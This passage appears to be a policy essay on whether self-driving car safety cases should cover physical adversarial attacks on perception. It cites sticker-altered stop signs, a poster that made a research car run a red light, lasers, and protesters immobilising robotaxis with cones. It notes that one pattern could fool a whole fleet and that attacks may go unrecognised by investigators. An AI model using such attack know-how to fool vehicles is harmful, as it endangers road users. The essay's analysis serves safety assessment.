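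Assessing cybersecurity separately from driving makes sense for stolen encryption keys or hacked servers, which have little to do with how well a car drives. It works less well for a stop sign altered with stickers. The principle about obeying signs has no exception for altered ones, so on a plain reading, a car that drives past one without stopping has broken it. But the officials who assess driving might leave the attack to the cybersecurity assessors, who might consider it a driving problem.

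### The argument for including attacks

A manufacturer can have good reason to include physical attacks in its safety case even if nobody settles which standard they belong to. The argument has four premises:

1. The safety standard covers foreseeable driving conditions.
2. Physical attacks on perception are foreseeable.
3. Some of these attacks could make a car drive dangerously.
4. Present evidence does not put a limit on that risk.

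If all four are true, a safety case that omits physical attacks is incomplete. The car may still be acceptably safe, but its manufacturer has not shown that it is.

Regulators expect cars to cope with foreseeable conditions, but they often qualify that expectation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a British proposal that automated lane-keeping systems must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions". A manufacturer could accept that an attack was foreseeable and argue that it could not have prevented the collision. That may well be true of some attacks, but the manufacturer should make the argument in the safety case, where an assessor can check it, rather than leave attacks out.

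A manufacturer might instead try to exclude attacks from the ODD, as it can exclude snow. A car can stop when it detects snow, but it can't detect an attack that has already fooled it, so the exclusion would formally protect the manufacturer without making road users safer. It would also be hard to reconcile with the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on the proposed global regulation, describes a safety case that must demonstrate that the car can perform the entire driving task safely.

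The second premise seems easy to accept, since researchers have published attacks on sign recognition since 2017 and some have reported their results directly to manufacturers, but the word "reasonably" complicates it. In a 1949 British case, Lord Uthwatt said that a driver need not anticipate every kind of folly, but cannot ignore the kinds that experience has shown to be common. By that test, a manufacturer could argue that it need not anticipate attacks that almost never happen. But a manufacturer has years to prepare and a large body of research to consult, while a driver has to judge other people's behaviour within seconds. Under cybersecurity rules, manufacturers are already expected to plan for attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

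Research vehicles provide good evidence for the third premise. A printed poster made an automated car in Karlsruhe run a red light, and a laser made a small automated vehicle hit an inflatable car. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that such an attack can make a commercial robotaxi crash. The best evidence against the premise comes from the tests of production cars, where most attempts to hide signs had no effect, though a few worked every time. The premise is therefore probably true of at least some commercial cars, but someone who thinks a safety case should address only demonstrated failures could reasonably reject it for robotaxis.

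The fourth premise is true of the published evidence. Certified defences do put a limit on the risk, but mostly for small patches in image classification. Companies may have better private evidence, but it would not help a safety case that omits attacks, because the safety case is where the company should present that evidence.

### Bricks, missing signs and the criminal law

People could sabotage roads long before cars had cameras. In Florida in 1996, three young men died when a lorry hit their car at a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for removing the sign, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can still pull down a sign or drop a brick from a bridge without knowing anything about neural networks.

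A brick is about as dangerous to a human driver as to an automated car, and a missing sign can mislead both, which is a good reason not to demand that automated cars withstand every attack. Sophisticated attacks are probably also less likely because simple ones are available, since few people who want to hurt somebody will spend months optimising an adversarial pattern when they could use a brick.

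The comparison is less convincing for changes that would fool a car but not a careful human, such as a few stickers on a stop sign. In those cases, replacing the human with the car has created a new danger. Other attacks might also fool a careful human. For example, a careful driver on a dark road might brake for a projected pedestrian, in which case the car has done no worse.

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners, who rated images of clean and altered stop signs and road surfaces. Participants agreed less strongly that the altered images showed a stop sign or clear lane lines, but on average they still tended to agree that an AI system would cope with the altered scenes. Participants only looked at images and videos, so the survey did not test whether anyone would stop at the altered sign.

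Another objection is that interfering with traffic is already a crime. In England and Wales, someone who tampers with a road sign can face up to seven years in prison if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A poster that misleads a car but looks harmless to people could be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors might have to prove that the defendant knew what it would do. The law presumably deters some people, but hacking a car is also a crime, and UNECE still requires manufacturers to protect against it.

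The lack of confirmed attacks is a stronger objection. There appears to be no well-documented case of someone using an adversarial pattern to crash an automated car on a public road. A manufacturer could fairly argue that its engineers would save more lives by improving how its cars handle school buses and roadworks, where automated cars are known to fail.

People have already exploited the behaviour of robotaxis by simpler means than optimised adversarial patterns. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car would immobilise it, and they posted videos encouraging others to do the same. The trick stopped cars instead of crashing them, but it suggests that some people will use an easy method once it is public.

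Investigators might also fail to recognise an attack. A lamp or projector leaves nothing behind, and stickers can look like ordinary vandalism. If the car's log records only "no sign detected", investigators cannot tell from it why the car missed the sign. Witnesses may be little help. Zhang and colleagues also showed each participant a video of an attack on a simulated car, which either overshot a stop sign or swerved into a truck. In both cases, participants generally did not believe an attack was the cause.

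### One flaw in a whole fleet

A pattern that fools one self-driving car may fool every car with the same software, wherever somebody puts up a copy, whereas a brick dropped from a bridge endangers only the cars below.

Suppose human drivers and an automated fleet both misread altered signs one time in 1,000. Different signs fool different people, so about one human driver in 1,000 misreads any given sign. In the fleet, however, one sign in 1,000 could fool every car while the rest fool none. The average error rates are equal, but an attacker can search for the sign that fools the whole fleet and put copies at a hundred junctions.

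A flaw can spread still further if several manufacturers buy the same sign-recognition software from a supplier. UNECE requires each manufacturer to identify and manage risks from its suppliers, but a manufacturer may know little about how a supplier trained its model. However, the tests of production cars suggest that many patterns do not transfer between companies' software, which limits how far a single attack can spread.

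Shared software also makes repairs easier, because a company can update thousands of cars within days, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver. But a fast update may not fix the problem, as Waymo's school bus recall showed. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" without specifying how long that is.

### What miles without an attack can prove

Waymo's crash record is probably the best evidence that a driverless car can be safe in ordinary traffic. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo also claims 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists.

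A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied data for this analysis too, and the department cautions that the results may not apply to other companies. Still, two different kinds of data show large reductions.

None of these figures measures resistance to attack. To see what a record like this can show, let p be the probability per mile of a crash caused by an attack on perception. If p is constant, the probability of driving n miles without such a crash is about e^(−pn), as in the earlier calculation for road deaths.

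The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean record very unlikely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Waymo has since reported more than 200 million miles. If no attack caused a crash in any of them, the upper bound is 3 divided by 200 million, or about one crash every 67 million miles. The fleet drives about 380,000 miles a day, so even that record would not rule out two such crashes a year.

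The bound also holds only if future miles resemble past ones, and an attack can become common as soon as somebody publishes it. The probability of a crash per mile is really a product,

p = a × q

where a is the number of attacks that a car meets per mile and q is the probability that an attack causes a crash. If nobody has attacked the fleet, a has been zero and the record contains no information about q. Suppose q is 50 per cent, and a newly published trick raises a to one attack per million miles. The fleet would then have one crash every two million miles, about 33 times the upper bound, although nothing about the cars had changed.

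A company can estimate q by attacking its own cars on a test track, but not by driving more ordinary miles. By the same formula, 300 independent attacks without a dangerous failure would give an upper bound of 1 per cent for q. But this bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker would look for something the company had not tried. The company can make the test more convincing by hiring outsiders who know its defences and paying them for every failure they find.

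A safety case can support limited claims about deliberate attack. It could specify the attacker's access, equipment and budget, and report how the whole car behaved when skilled people attacked it within those limits. Where a certified defence exists, it could state the patch size the proof covers. It could also describe how the company would notice an attack that its tests had missed, and how quickly it could respond.

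The speed of that response can matter a great deal. At one crash every two million miles, a fleet driving 380,000 miles a day would have a crash about every five days, or around six before a software fix that took a month. If the company recognised the attack and withdrew its cars from the affected streets within a day, the expected number would be about 0.2.
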